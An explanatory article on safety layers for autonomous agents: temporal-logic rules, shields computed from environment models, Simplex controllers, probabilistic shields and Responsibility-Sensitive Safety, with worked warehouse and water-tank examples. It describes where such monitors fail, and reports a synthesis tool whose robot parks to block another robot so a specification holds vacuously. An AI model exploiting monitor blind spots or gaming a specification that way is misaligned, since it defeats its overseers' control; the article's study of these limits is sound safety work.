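# Explicit rules and environment models as a safety layer for autonomous agents

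## What a rule, an environment model and a safety layer are

An autonomous agent is a robot or computer program that chooses its own actions to reach a goal someone has given it. Delivery robots, self-driving cars and language models that operate software tools are examples. Much of their behaviour is learned, and nobody can determine everything a trained network might do by inspecting it. One response is to leave the agent unchanged and put a second, simpler component between it and the world. That component holds explicit rules, written in a formal language, and an explicit description of the environment. It stops or replaces any action that would break a rule.

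The idea is older than modern machine learning. By the mid-1990s, control engineers were wrapping untrusted controllers in trusted ones, and AI planning researchers were writing formal conditions against doing harm at about the same time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes the same ingredients for highly capable AI systems: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a proof outsiders can audit. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so a system with a valid proof can still do harm if that model is wrong.

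### The parts, in one warehouse

For example, a warehouse robot might fetch bins from aisles where people also pick goods by hand. Its only rule is to never enter an occupied aisle. The agent is the robot's navigation software. It might be a neural network trained to finish deliveries quickly, but the rest of the example does not depend on how it works.

The specification is the rule in a form that a program can evaluate. It needs two terms, each true or false at every moment. *Enter* is true when the robot is crossing the line at the mouth of the aisle, and *occupied* is true when a person is between the shelves. The rule forbids both from being true at once. It does not cover a person who walks into the aisle after the robot has gone in. A stricter rule, that robot and person never share an aisle, would cover this case, but the robot could not ensure that by itself because it does not control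 where people walk.

The environment model describes the states the warehouse can be in and how they change. Suppose the loaded robot travels at v = 2 metres per second and brakes at a = 0.5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, or 4 metres. If it is closer to the line than that, it will cross even if it brakes, and at full speed it will cross within two seconds. Suppose also that the engineer who built the model assumed people walk at up to 1.5 metres per second, so a person can cover 3 metres in those two seconds.

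The safety layer combines the rule and the model. When the robot reaches the 4-metre mark, the layer checks that the aisle is empty and that everyone is more than 3 metres from its entrances. If so, according to the model, nobody can be inside when the robot crosses the line, and the robot may continue. Otherwise the layer applies the brakes. The rule alone would not trigger braking at this point, because the robot has not yet broken it. The layer needs the model to predict that continuing could lead to a violation two seconds later. Researchers call such a layer a shield when an algorithm computes it from the rule and the model so that it allows only actions after which the agent can still follow the rule.

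### Rules about sequences of events

Engineers often write these rules in linear temporal logic, which is ordinary true-or-false logic with added operators for describing later moments. The logic treats time as a series of steps, which in this example are a tenth of a second each.

| Operator | Symbol | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | G | G ¬(enter ∧ occupied) | At no step does the robot cross the line while a person is in the aisle. |
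| next | X | G (occupied → X ¬enter) | Whenever a person is in the aisle, the robot does not cross the line one step later. |
| eventually | F | F delivered | At some step the bin arrives. |
| until | U | ¬enter U released | The robot stays out until a supervisor releases the aisle, and the release does come. |

Formulas are built from the inside out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts with *r*, which must hold now, and adds X *g*, which requires *g* to hold one step later. It then joins the two with "or" and puts "always" in front, giving G(r ∨ X g). The warehouse formula for "next" has the same shape, because it amounts to "at every step, either the aisle is empty now or the robot does not enter at the next step".

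A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens. Alshiekh and colleagues define this precisely: if a sequence of events breaks the rule, it does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. Some safety properties can be checked at each moment separately, such as the rule that the level in a water tank must never fall below one litre. Others require memory of earlier events, such as the rule that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds after it opens.

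A liveness property is a rule that something good eventually happens, such as the delivery in the table. No finite sequence of events can break it, because the bin might still arrive later. A runtime monitor, a program that watches events as they occur, can therefore report a broken safety property at the moment of the breach but can never report that a liveness property has failed. Adding a deadline solves this problem. "Delivered within ten minutes" is a safety property, because the monitor can report a breach if the bin hasn't arrived when the ten minutes are up. A plan with a last step also solves it, because the rule can be checked when the plan ends. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on agents built from language models, treats plans as finite sequences for which every formula is either true or false at the end.

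"Safety" also has a looser meaning. Dalrymple and colleagues use it to mean the most important requirements on a system's behaviour, whatever their logical form. For example, the requirement that a patient eventually gets her medicine is a liveness property, but most people would call it a matter of safety.

Counting only violations of the aisle rule would give a perfect score to a robot that stays parked in its charging bay and delivers nothing. Dantas and colleagues therefore measure a safe success rate, which is the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly while keeping the rule.

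Designers also have to decide how strictly an agent must follow a rule. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and the designer may attach a penalty to forbidden entries. Suppose driving straight through earns 10 points more than waiting, and the penalty is 100 points. If *p* is the probability that somebody is in the aisle, the expected penalty is 100*p* points, so entering gives a higher expected score whenever *p* is below 10%. A robot that estimates the probability at 5% therefore drives in. A penalty of 1,000 points lowers the threshold to 1%, but any finite penalty leaves it above zero.

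A hard constraint removes the forbidden action from the agent's options, so the agent never weighs the action's benefits against a penalty. An agent usually has to incur a penalty to learn from it, whereas the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues enforces the rule even while the agent is learning. Some trade-off remains, though. Sensors give probabilities, so someone has to choose the probability at which the safety layer treats an aisle as occupied.

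### Safe in the model, unsafe in the world

The safety layer uses readings from a laser scanner or a camera to determine whether "occupied" is true now, a step called grounding. Suppose a picker is kneeling behind a pallet, below the height that the scanner covers. Grounding wrongly sets "occupied" to false, nobody else is within 3 metres, and the layer lets the robot into the occupied aisle. A better proof would not have prevented this, because every step of the check was correct but its input was false.

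Now suppose the sensors are perfect. A woman is standing 4 metres from the far entrance, outside the 3-metre limit, so the layer lets the robot pass its 4-metre mark. She starts running at 3 metres a second and enters the aisle 1.33 seconds later, when the robot is 1.33 metres from the line. The layer brakes at once, but the robot needs 4 metres to stop, so it stops 2.67 metres inside the aisle. The environment model treats this sequence of events as impossible.

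Over-approximation is the standard remedy for the second failure. The engineer makes the model allow at least everything the real environment can do, so that whatever is safe in the model is safe in reality. Alshiekh and colleagues require this of the simplified model behind their shield, and Dalrymple and colleagues ask for it wherever it is feasible. It makes the layer more cautious. If people in the model can run at 8 metres a second, the layer needs 16 metres of clear floor around each entrance, and on a busy shift the robot may wait all day. The kneeling picker is harder to handle this way. A model could allow for a scanner that misses people, but then no reading from it would establish that an aisle is empty.

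Published systems are built on modelling choices much like the walking-speed limit. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a safety check for autonomous vehicles that computes where the vehicle and its neighbour could be over the next few moments. The computation assumes that the neighbour keeps its present speed and direction. This may be nearly true over a short enough horizon, but a driver who swerves leaves the predicted area, so the area is not an over-approximation, which would have to include the swerve.

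A model can also be too narrow and too cautious at the same time. In the student project *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that tries to keep a person from walking into lava on a 15-by-15 grid. Before each step, the robot's software checks the step against a model of the person that includes only which way the person is facing and how near the lava is. They point out that a person could zigzag into the lava without ever facing it, and the model would give no warning. In another run, the robot blocked a person whose route passed close to the lava without touching it. Widening the model to catch the zigzag would presumably have produced more unnecessary interventions like this one.

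### Before, during and after an action

Dantas and colleagues group checks on language-model agents by whether the checks happen before, during or after execution. The same grouping works for the warehouse.

Before the robot moves, a program can compare its whole route with the day's roster and find that the route goes through aisle 6 while a picker is due there. Only at this stage can a check catch, with little effort, a move that looks harmless but causes trouble twenty moves later. However, this check uses the least current information, since the roster records where people should be. A check on each action uses current readings but looks only a short way ahead. Dantas and colleagues consider run-time monitoring the most mature form of enforcement for language-model agents, but note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

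Checking the record after an incident can't prevent that incident, but it can reveal that the environment model was wrong if the record comes from a source other than the safety layer's own inputs. In the incident with the kneeling picker, the robot's log has "occupied" as false throughout, so a program that searches this log for violations finds none. Discovering the breach requires a second camera or a complaint from the picker.

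### Where the design comes from

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) works out how a planner could obey something like Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state to a goal. In one example, the user orders a software agent to free disk space, and the agent deletes irreplaceable documents that have no backup. The paper guards against this with "dont-disturb" conditions, such as the condition that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. The agent may not make this false for any file for which it was true at the start. Violations that existed beforehand do not count against the agent, so an agent that does nothing satisfies every such condition, which means that a set of them can never be contradictory.

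Every action in their planner carries an explicit list of its effects. Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each effect with each condition and works out when the one would break the other. It then has four possible repairs:

- **Disavow:** the effect was already true before the agent started, so the action does no new damage.
- **Confront:** the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, and the planner makes sure that they are absent.
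- **Evade:** the planner arranges for the condition to hold in spite of the effect.
- **Refuse:** the planner drops the action and looks for another.

Deleting the file *paper.tex* would break the tape condition if no copy exists. The file is there at the start and deletion always removes it, which rules out disavowing and confronting. The planner must copy the file to tape first or leave it alone. If no safe plan exists, the agent refuses the order. A weaker kind of condition, "restore", requires the agent to clean up after itself, for instance by compressing files again after reading them, unless that conflicts with the order.

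Weld and Etzioni considered replacing their conditions with a utility function, which gives every state of the world a score. They concede that a utility function can express more, but it requires the planner to find the best plan, which in the worst case means examining all of them. With conditions, the planner can accept any plan that reaches the goal without violating them, and checking an action against a condition takes little computation. This simplicity depends on three assumptions: the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, nothing except the agent changes the world, and actions have fully predictable effects. The example of the kneeling picker violates the first assumption, and that of the running woman violates the second. Weld and Etzioni end the paper by asking how to weaken these assumptions.

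Their check is part of the planner. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a design for military robots, is outside the robot's controller and acts after the controller has chosen what to do. Alvarez and colleagues describe it as a reasoning component that checks whether a behaviour is ethically allowed and constrains its execution if it is not. Their own robot follows a later design by the researchers Vanderelst and Winfield, in which one module generates possible behaviours, another predicts their outcomes and another rates them. When every option fails, the generator produces more. Placing the check outside the controller lets engineers replace the controller without rewriting the rules.

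Simplex, the control engineers' version of a safety layer, was designed for upgrading software in factories that had to keep running. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, observed that the usual protection, a majority vote among several computers, works badly when the software changes. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them and the improvement is lost. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Simplex keeps a trusted safety controller beside the new software. Sha and colleagues divided the machinery's states into operational states, mishap states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between, and defined a safety specification as a condition that excludes the mishap states. They demonstrated the design on an inverted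 pendulum, which falls over unless a controller keeps it upright, and invited spectators to insert bugs into the control software while it ran. By their account, changes could improve the control but never degrade it. The design assumes that the state of the machinery is observable, so it also has a grounding problem.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with two sorting programs, one slow and proven correct, the other fast and unproven. The fast program may only rearrange the list, and a quick check confirms that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, so Simplex rejects any command that might take the machine outside the region where the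 simple controller can keep it stable. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the older control laws of the Boeing 747.

The switch to the simple controller has to happen early enough for that controller to keep the system within the allowed states. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's lecture slides on an earlier article by Sha, compares switching at the boundary of those states to stopping a car just before it hits a wall. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it satisfies all the constraints, and as recoverable if the simple controller, starting there, can keep the system within the recoverable states from then on. In the warehouse the simple controller is the brake, and when the aisle ahead is occupied, the recoverable states are those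 at least v²/2a from the line. Software acts in steps, so a common technique is to shrink this region by the most that the state can change in one step. At 2 metres a second and ten steps a second, that is 0.2 metres, so the robot should brake 4.2 metres from the line, and the 4-metre mark was slightly too late.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash stops the safety controller or the switching logic, the guarantee is lost. The design is still in use despite this weakness, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to systems with deep-learning components. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds that the switching logic is still limited by how well engineers can describe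 the region from which the system can recover.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

A proof covers every sequence of events that the model allows, including those that nobody thought to test, but it does not cover the case of the kneeling picker. Arguments about the approach as a whole can reveal an assumption that a proof depends on, such as that somebody can write an adequate model of a hospital or a city, but they do not measure how often the assumption fails.

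Simulation lets an experimenter run the safety layer in a world that differs from its model and count the violations. However, a programmer also wrote the simulated people, so they will not start running, for example, unless the programmer thought of it. Tests of language-model agents give real models realistic tools and measure how often they break rules and how much work they still complete when a safety layer blocks them. The results are specific to the models and tasks tested, and there are few results so far. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine principal claims the lowest grade of certainty because each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

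Any kind of testing also has a statistical limit. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without a safety driver stepping in, which suggests that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. At 95% confidence, the bound is nearer three failures in a million miles. Neither figure still applies if conditions change. For instance, they note that other drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

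Studies of people who write and read rules can test whether a formula means what its author intended. Someone shown G ¬(enter ∧ occupied) may well think, wrongly, that it protects a picker who walks in after the robot. Such studies can measure how common this misreading is, but not what harm it causes in a working warehouse. Measuring harm requires records from systems in use, where situations such as a picker standing behind a pallet or a woman running for the exit do occur. These records seldom include a comparable site without the safety layer, and the company that runs the system usually decides what goes into them.

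## Proofs about finite models: computing which actions a rule allows

When an environment model has finitely many states, a program can check each state to find which actions leave the agent able to keep the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues published an algorithm that does this for learning agents, and later work on shields builds on it. The warehouse robot's braking distance came from a single formula, but most combinations of rule and environment have no such formula, so the algorithm finds the equivalent of a braking distance by search.

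### A tank with six levels

A small version of the water tank in their paper illustrates every step. The permitted water levels are the whole numbers from 0 to 5. The tank overflows above 5, and 0 is only the lowest permitted mark, so the level can also fall below it. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve. An open valve changes the level by 0 to +2 per step, depending on the inflow and how much water people draw, and a closed valve changes it by −1 or 0. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least two steps, including the step in which it switches.

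A check that looks one step ahead lets the agent open the valve at level 3, because the level can rise to 5 at most. But the wear rule then requires the valve to stay open for another step, and the level can reach 7. The one-step check detects this danger only after the valve is open, when leaving it open may flood the room and closing it breaks the wear rule.

The algorithm first turns the rule into an automaton, a finite set of states with arrows between them. The automaton reads each event in turn and follows the matching arrow. Half of the wear rule is G((closed ∧ X open) → X X open), and the other half is the same formula with "open" and "closed" exchanged. To check the whole rule, the automaton must track the valve's position and whether the valve is free to switch, which takes four states. If the valve switches too early or the level leaves the range, the automaton enters a fifth state,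 the error state, and stays there.

The environment abstraction is a second automaton that tracks the water level and lists how it can change with the valve open or closed. It leaves out whatever the rule does not depend on, such as the water's temperature. The program pairs each of the four rule states with each of the six levels, which gives 24 combined states, plus the error state.

The program then treats the combined states as positions in a game. In every round, the agent sets the valve and the environment picks the change in level. The agent loses if the game reaches the error state. Treating the environment as an opponent that plays to win covers every sequence of changes that the model allows, including the worst.

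Let W₀ be the set of all 24 states. The program keeps a state in W₀ only if at least one action leads to states in W₀ whatever the environment does. The remaining states form W₁. The program repeats the test on W₁ to get W₂, and stops when a pass removes no states.

In the tank, the first pass removes three states. If the agent has just opened the valve and the level is now 4 or 5, the valve must stay open and the level can reach 6 or 7. If the agent has just closed it and the level is 0, the level can fall to −1. The second pass removes nothing, so the other 21 states form the winning set, from which the agent can keep the rule for ever. The shield allows an action only if all its possible results are in that set:

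| Valve | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed, free to switch | open | open or stay closed | stay closed | stay closed | stay closed | stay closed |
| just opened | stay open | stay open | stay open | stay open | lost | lost |
| open, free to switch | stay open | stay open | stay open or close | stay open or close | close | close |
| just closed | lost | stay closed | stay closed | stay closed | stay closed | stay closed |

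The shield allows opening the valve only at level 0 or 1, because from level 2 the water could rise to 4 with the valve just opened, which is a lost state. The program computes all this before the agent starts, so the shield then only has to look up the current state.

Sometimes the computation removes every state. Suppose the valve had to hold its position for three steps. Opening at level 0 could then take the level to 6, and staying closed could take it to −1, so level 0 with a closed valve is lost. Level 1 is lost too, because a closed valve may let the level drop to 0, and further passes remove more states until the winning set is empty. An empty winning set proves that no controller can guarantee the rule in this model. The remedy has to be a larger tank or a weaker rule.

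The original tank holds 100 litres and has a three-second hold. Its game has 602 states, and the shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. As in the small tank, this is because the level must stay below the limit, here 100 litres, and three seconds at up to 2 litres a second can add 6 litres.

### What the proof covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of such a shield. The first, correctness, is that every sequence of events the agent, shield and environment can produce together obeys the rule, as long as the environment stays within the abstraction. The second is that the shield always has at least one action to offer. Both hold because every state in the winning set has at least one action that keeps the system in the set.

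The other property is minimal interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. The proof uses an environment that gives every move in the abstraction a probability above zero. After a blocked action, the opponent in the game can force a violation within finitely many moves, and in this environment those moves happen by chance with positive probability.

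The shield therefore interferes as little as possible given only the information in the abstraction. Like any layer built on an over-approximation, it can still be too cautious. If the inflow never actually raises the level by more than 1 per step, opening at level 3 leads to level 5 at worst, and the shield blocks it unnecessarily.

Underestimating the inflow is worse. Suppose the true inflow is one unit higher than the engineer assumed, so that an open valve changes the level by +1 to +3. If the agent opens the valve at level 0, the level can rise to 3 and then, because the valve has to stay open, to 6. The shield would force this move even if the agent chose to wait, because opening is the only action in the table at level 0 with a closed valve. With the correct inflow, the algorithm removes every state, because opening is never safe and keeping the valve closed eventually makes the level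 too low.

After the first jump of 3, the shield also stops protecting the tank. The abstraction has no such jump, and the algorithm counts any departure from the abstraction as a win for the agent, since the agent only has to succeed in environments that match it. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all positions after a departure into one "paradise state", from which the agent always wins, so a shield built exactly this way allows every action from then on. An engineer could use the jump as an alarm, because it proves that the abstraction is wrong. In the small tank, the alarm comes when the level is 3 and the valve has a step left to run, so the operator can save the tank only by breaking the wear rule.

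### Before or after the agent

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent chose and, if it is unsafe, substitutes a safe one. This second kind works even with an agent that cannot be retrained, because the agent needs no information about the shield.

When a post-posed shield corrects a learning agent, the designer can either penalize the agent for the action it proposed or give it the reward that the substitute earned. A penalty teaches the agent to avoid the unsafe action without ever carrying it out, but the final policy (the agent's way of choosing actions) may still contain some unsafe choices. If the agent receives the substitute's reward instead, it has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Either way, the shield has to remain in place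 after training. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one, so that the substitute is closer to what the agent was trying to do.

A learning algorithm can keep its mathematical guarantees when a shield is added. Theorists usually describe a learning agent's environment as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action in each state leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. An environment with a shield attached is another Markov decision process. An algorithm that provably finds the best policy in any such process therefore finds the best policy the shield permits, provided it can see the shield's state as well as the environment's. In the tank example, the agent would need to know both the level and whether the valve is free to switch.

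### Limits on probability

The tank's shield blocks any action that might lead to a violation, however unlikely this is. In a factory where a transporter could in principle turn into the robot's path at any moment, such a shield may block nearly everything, or the winning set may be empty. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare risks instead. Their program computes, for each action, the lowest probability of an eventual violation that the agent can still achieve after taking it. The shield allows an action *a* if

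δ × risk(*a*) ≤ risk(safest action),

where the designer sets the threshold δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, at δ = 0.5 an action may carry up to twice the lowest risk, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. If the safest action carries no risk, any δ above zero blocks every action that carries some.

Jansen and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable risk from every state is the same with the shield as without it, because the shield never blocks the safest action. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will achieve this risk, since it may keep choosing the riskiest action the shield allows.

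These choices can add up. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three steps. In each of the first two, the agent can choose between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of immediate failure. The last step carries an unavoidable 10% risk, so the lowest total risk is 10%. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the risky action both times, because each time it raises the lowest possible risk over the remaining steps from 10% to 19%, which is less than double. An agent that takes both risks fails with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. With ten optional risks in a row, the shield would still allow every one, and an agent that took them all would fail with probability 69%.

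If the designer wants to keep the total below 20%, the agent may take the second risk only if it declined the first. The shield therefore has to keep a record of what the agent has done. But even a shield with a complete record cannot have both of the properties that Alshiekh and colleagues proved for absolute rules.

Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into the left or right aisle. In each aisle it can take a safe route or one that ends in a collision, and the designer accepts a 50% chance of collision. A robot that would collide in only one aisle is within the limit, whichever aisle that is, but a robot that would collide in both is certain to crash. The shield has information only about the aisle the robot is in. If it blocks the collision route in either aisle, it interferes with a robot that was within the limit, and if it blocks neither, it fails to stop the robot that would collide in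 both. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every acceptable policy alone.

A designer can still guarantee either that the shield never interferes with an acceptable policy or that the total risk stays within the limit. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield provides the first guarantee by assuming that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible in the situations that did not arise, but the total risk can exceed the limit. Their pessimistic shield provides the second by assuming the worst about those situations. In their tests, it was as restrictive as a shield that tolerates no risk.

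They also define a "saturated" shield, which enforces the limit and cannot permit any more policies without breaking it. In the coin example, such a shield might allow the collision route on the left and block it on the right. They prove that every model has a saturated shield, but they have no algorithm that produces one directly. Instead, they start with a strict shield and go through records of the agent's past choices, permitting each one if the worst-case risk stays within the limit. The shield is safe at every stage and approaches a saturated one. It can also be extended during use, but only between runs, because changing it mid-run can let the total risk exceed the limit.

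In their simulated power-management task, the unshielded agent failed with a probability of 47.9%. A variant of the threshold shield that adds δ to the lowest risk did not change this probability. A shield that tolerates no risk reduced it to zero and allowed 77.1% of the agent's choices. With a limit of 5%, the shield built from records allowed 84.8% of the choices and reduced the failure probability to 5.0%.

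All these percentages depend on the model's probabilities being correct. Specifying how often each change occurs, as a probabilistic shield requires, is a much stronger claim about the world than specifying which changes are possible, which is all the tank's shield requires.

### How quickly the states multiply

The search is fast enough for models with many thousands of states, but each new variable multiplies the number of states. For a factory with 50 places, in which a service robot and three transporters move in turn, the model of Jansen and colleagues has 50⁴ × 4 states, or 25 million. Adding a fourth transporter raises this to more than 1.5 billion. If the model with three transporters also has to record which of 20 machines the robot has already inspected, it has 26 trillion states, because every combination of inspected and uninspected machines counts separately.

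Jansen and colleagues avoid the last of these increases by leaving out the inspections, which affect the robot's reward but not whether it collides. In their experiments, the part of the model that matters for safety was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the whole. They cannot leave out the transporters, because the robot might hit them.

Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, object that the computation for such games grows exponentially with the dimensions of the state and action spaces. They propose that the user specify directly which actions are unsafe in which situations, without an environment model. This avoids the computation, but the user must then work out where each action could lead. For the small tank, the user would have to realise without help that opening at level 2 is a mistake.

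### Models learned from data

Writing the abstraction by hand is slow, and it may be impossible for a machine with unknown inner workings. Jansen and colleagues learn part of theirs from data. They observe other agents, such as transporters, in small training arenas and count how often each one takes each exit when the robot is in a given rough position, such as near and to the north. They use the resulting frequencies as the probabilities in the model. This assumes that a transporter reacts only to the robot's rough direction and distance. It also gives zero probability to any move that never occurred in training, so a transporter that never reversed there cannot reverse in the model.

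*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that starts without a model and learns one while the agent trains. The program arranges every sequence of actions and observations so far as a branching tree. It then merges points in the tree whose recorded continuations agree, assuming that they are the same state of the environment. The merged tree is a finite automaton, and the program computes a shield from it by solving the same kind of game as before. Because of the merging, the shield can block an action in a situation where the agent has never tried it. The program regularly rebuilds the automaton and the shield as new data arrive.

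Waga and colleagues had to change both the standard merging algorithm and the game to make this work. Early in training, the standard algorithm treats many different situations as one because nothing yet contradicts it, and the shield then blocks harmless actions. They therefore allow a merge only if the two points share a long enough continuation. The original game would also block actions the agent has not tried yet, because the model has no safe result for them, so the agent could never explore. The modified game treats an unknown result as safe.

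They prove that the shield enforces the rule if the learned model over-approximates the real system and gives the same observations as the real system. A model learned from experience does not meet this condition at first. In the tank with the higher inflow, a shield based on observed rises of at most 2 would not forbid opening at level 0. The model includes a rise of 3 only after one has occurred.

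Enough data would close the gap, but the agent may never collect it, because the shield decides which actions the agent may try. Waga and colleagues answer that the shield will end up blocking all unsafe actions if the agent eventually tries every action still allowed, in runs long enough to reach every state. They claim safety only in this limit, and violations occur before it is reached. In one of their grid worlds, the shield reduced the average number of training runs with a violation from 6,996 to 5,623. The method also assumes that the same moves by the agent and the environment always produce the same response from the system.

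Researchers are still working on learned models for shields. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers probabilistic shields whose Markov decision process is learned from data, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents that learn from existing records. Heck and colleagues build shields that require full knowledge of the process, but note that they could use a learned model if it came with a formal guarantee of its accuracy.

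### Rules that assume a well-behaved environment

The rules so far only require the agent to avoid something. If the agent also has to achieve something, it usually depends on others. A warehouse robot cannot keep delivering bins from an aisle if a person may stand there for ever. Engineers therefore write rules of the form "if the environment behaves, the agent complies". In temporal logic, G F means "again and again", and the warehouse rule might be

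G F clear → G F delivered,

so that if the aisle clears again and again, bins arrive again and again.

In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. A robot that parks across the mouth of the aisle while a picker is inside keeps the aisle from ever clearing, so it satisfies the rule without delivering anything. Logicians say the rule holds vacuously.

The tank's shield can go wrong in a similar way, because its algorithm counts a departure from the model as a win. Suppose an engineer writes that an open valve always raises the level by at least 1, and adds as a fact about the environment that the level never exceeds 5. At level 5, an open valve then has no possible result in the model, so the algorithm concludes that the agent cannot lose by leaving it open. Limits the agent is supposed to respect belong in the rule, and a program should check that the model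 has at least one possible result for every action in every state.

Rules of the "again and again" type are harder to repair. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give an example using an existing tool called slugs. Their maze has two rows of three cells, and the rows connect only in the middle column. One robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners again and again, on the assumption that a second robot does the same with the other two corners. A sensible strategy is for each robot to wait until the other has cleared the middle. Instead, the tool produced a strategy in which the first robot waits for the second to go up, then moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The second robot can no longer reach that corner, so the assumption fails and the specification is formally satisfied.

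Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement called non-conflictingness. The environment must still be able to fulfil its assumption at every point that the agent's strategy can lead to. The robot therefore may not park in the corner, because the second robot could then no longer fulfil the assumption. If the environment does fulfil its assumption whenever it can, both halves of the rule hold.

No ordinary temporal-logic formula can express this requirement, because such a formula is true or false of a single sequence of events. If the second robot never reaches its corner, that sequence does not show whether the first robot was in the way or the second never tried, so the program must also examine other ways events could have continued. Majumdar and colleagues built this check into an algorithm for rules in which a list of "again and again" assumptions implies a list of "again and again" duties.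 Its running time grows with the square of the number of states, as it does for the standard algorithm.

In practice, the new algorithm took about ten times as long on the first set of mazes. In one with 20 rows, it took 201 seconds and returned a strategy with 5,799 states, compared with 21 seconds and 64 states for the standard method. But the smaller strategy was useless, because the standard method won every maze in this set by blocking the other robot. When Majumdar and colleagues changed the mazes to make blocking impossible, the strategies were closer in size, at 6,000 and 3,926 states for a maze with 20 rows.

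The repair works only if the environment is flexible enough to use whatever opening the agent leaves. Majumdar and colleagues describe a second robot that must return to the lower left corner to recharge before it can continue to the upper right. The first robot's strategy leaves the way to the upper right open but blocks the way back. The second robot therefore runs out of battery in the maze, even though it can still reach its goal in the model.

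## Proofs about physical models, and monitors that test the model

The search that produced the tank's shield needs a finite list of states. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so the engineer must round them off to get such a list. Alternatively, the engineer can use the method behind the warehouse robot's braking distance: describe the motion with equations, derive a safe distance from them, and prove that a vehicle that keeps this distance avoids a collision. The proof depends on physical quantities such as tyre grip, which can change along the road.

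### A following distance with a proof

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. All three researchers worked at Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology. They concede that no self-driving car can be sure of avoiding every accident. A car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop other cars from swerving into it, and a rule against being boxed in would keep it parked. RSS therefore aims only to ensure that the car never causes an accident. Its formulas express the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others.

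They want a proof because it would take about 30 billion miles of test driving to confirm a rate of at most one death per billion hours, and any change to the planning software would mean restarting the tests.

The simplest formula gives the gap that a car must keep from the car in front. In the worst case, the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is accelerating and takes a moment to respond.

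| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | follower's speed | 20 m/s |
| u | leader's speed | 20 m/s |
| ρ | follower's response time | 1 s |
| a | follower's highest acceleration during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b | braking that the follower will at least achieve | 4 m/s² |
| B | hardest braking expected of the leader | 8 m/s² |

The minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B,

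or zero if this comes out negative. In the example, the follower covers 21 metres during its response time and reaches 22 m/s. Braking from that speed at 4 m/s² takes another 60.5 metres. The leader needs 25 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25, or 56.5 metres.

The formula compares only the two cars' stopping positions. This is enough because the proof assumes that the follower brakes less hard than the leader. Once the leader is slower than the follower, it stays slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

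Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a "proper response" to cover a whole journey. When the gap becomes shorter than d, the follower may accelerate at no more than a for ρ seconds. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

The proof is by induction over stretches of the journey, each of which begins when the gap is safe. If the gap stays safe from then on, the cars cannot collide, because the gap would have to become unsafe before they touched. If the gap does become unsafe, it was at least d until that moment, which by definition leaves enough room for the proper response to prevent a collision. The response lasts until the gap is safe again, when the next stretch begins and the same argument applies. The car therefore never hits the one in front, provided that the leader never brakes harder than B and never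 rolls backwards.

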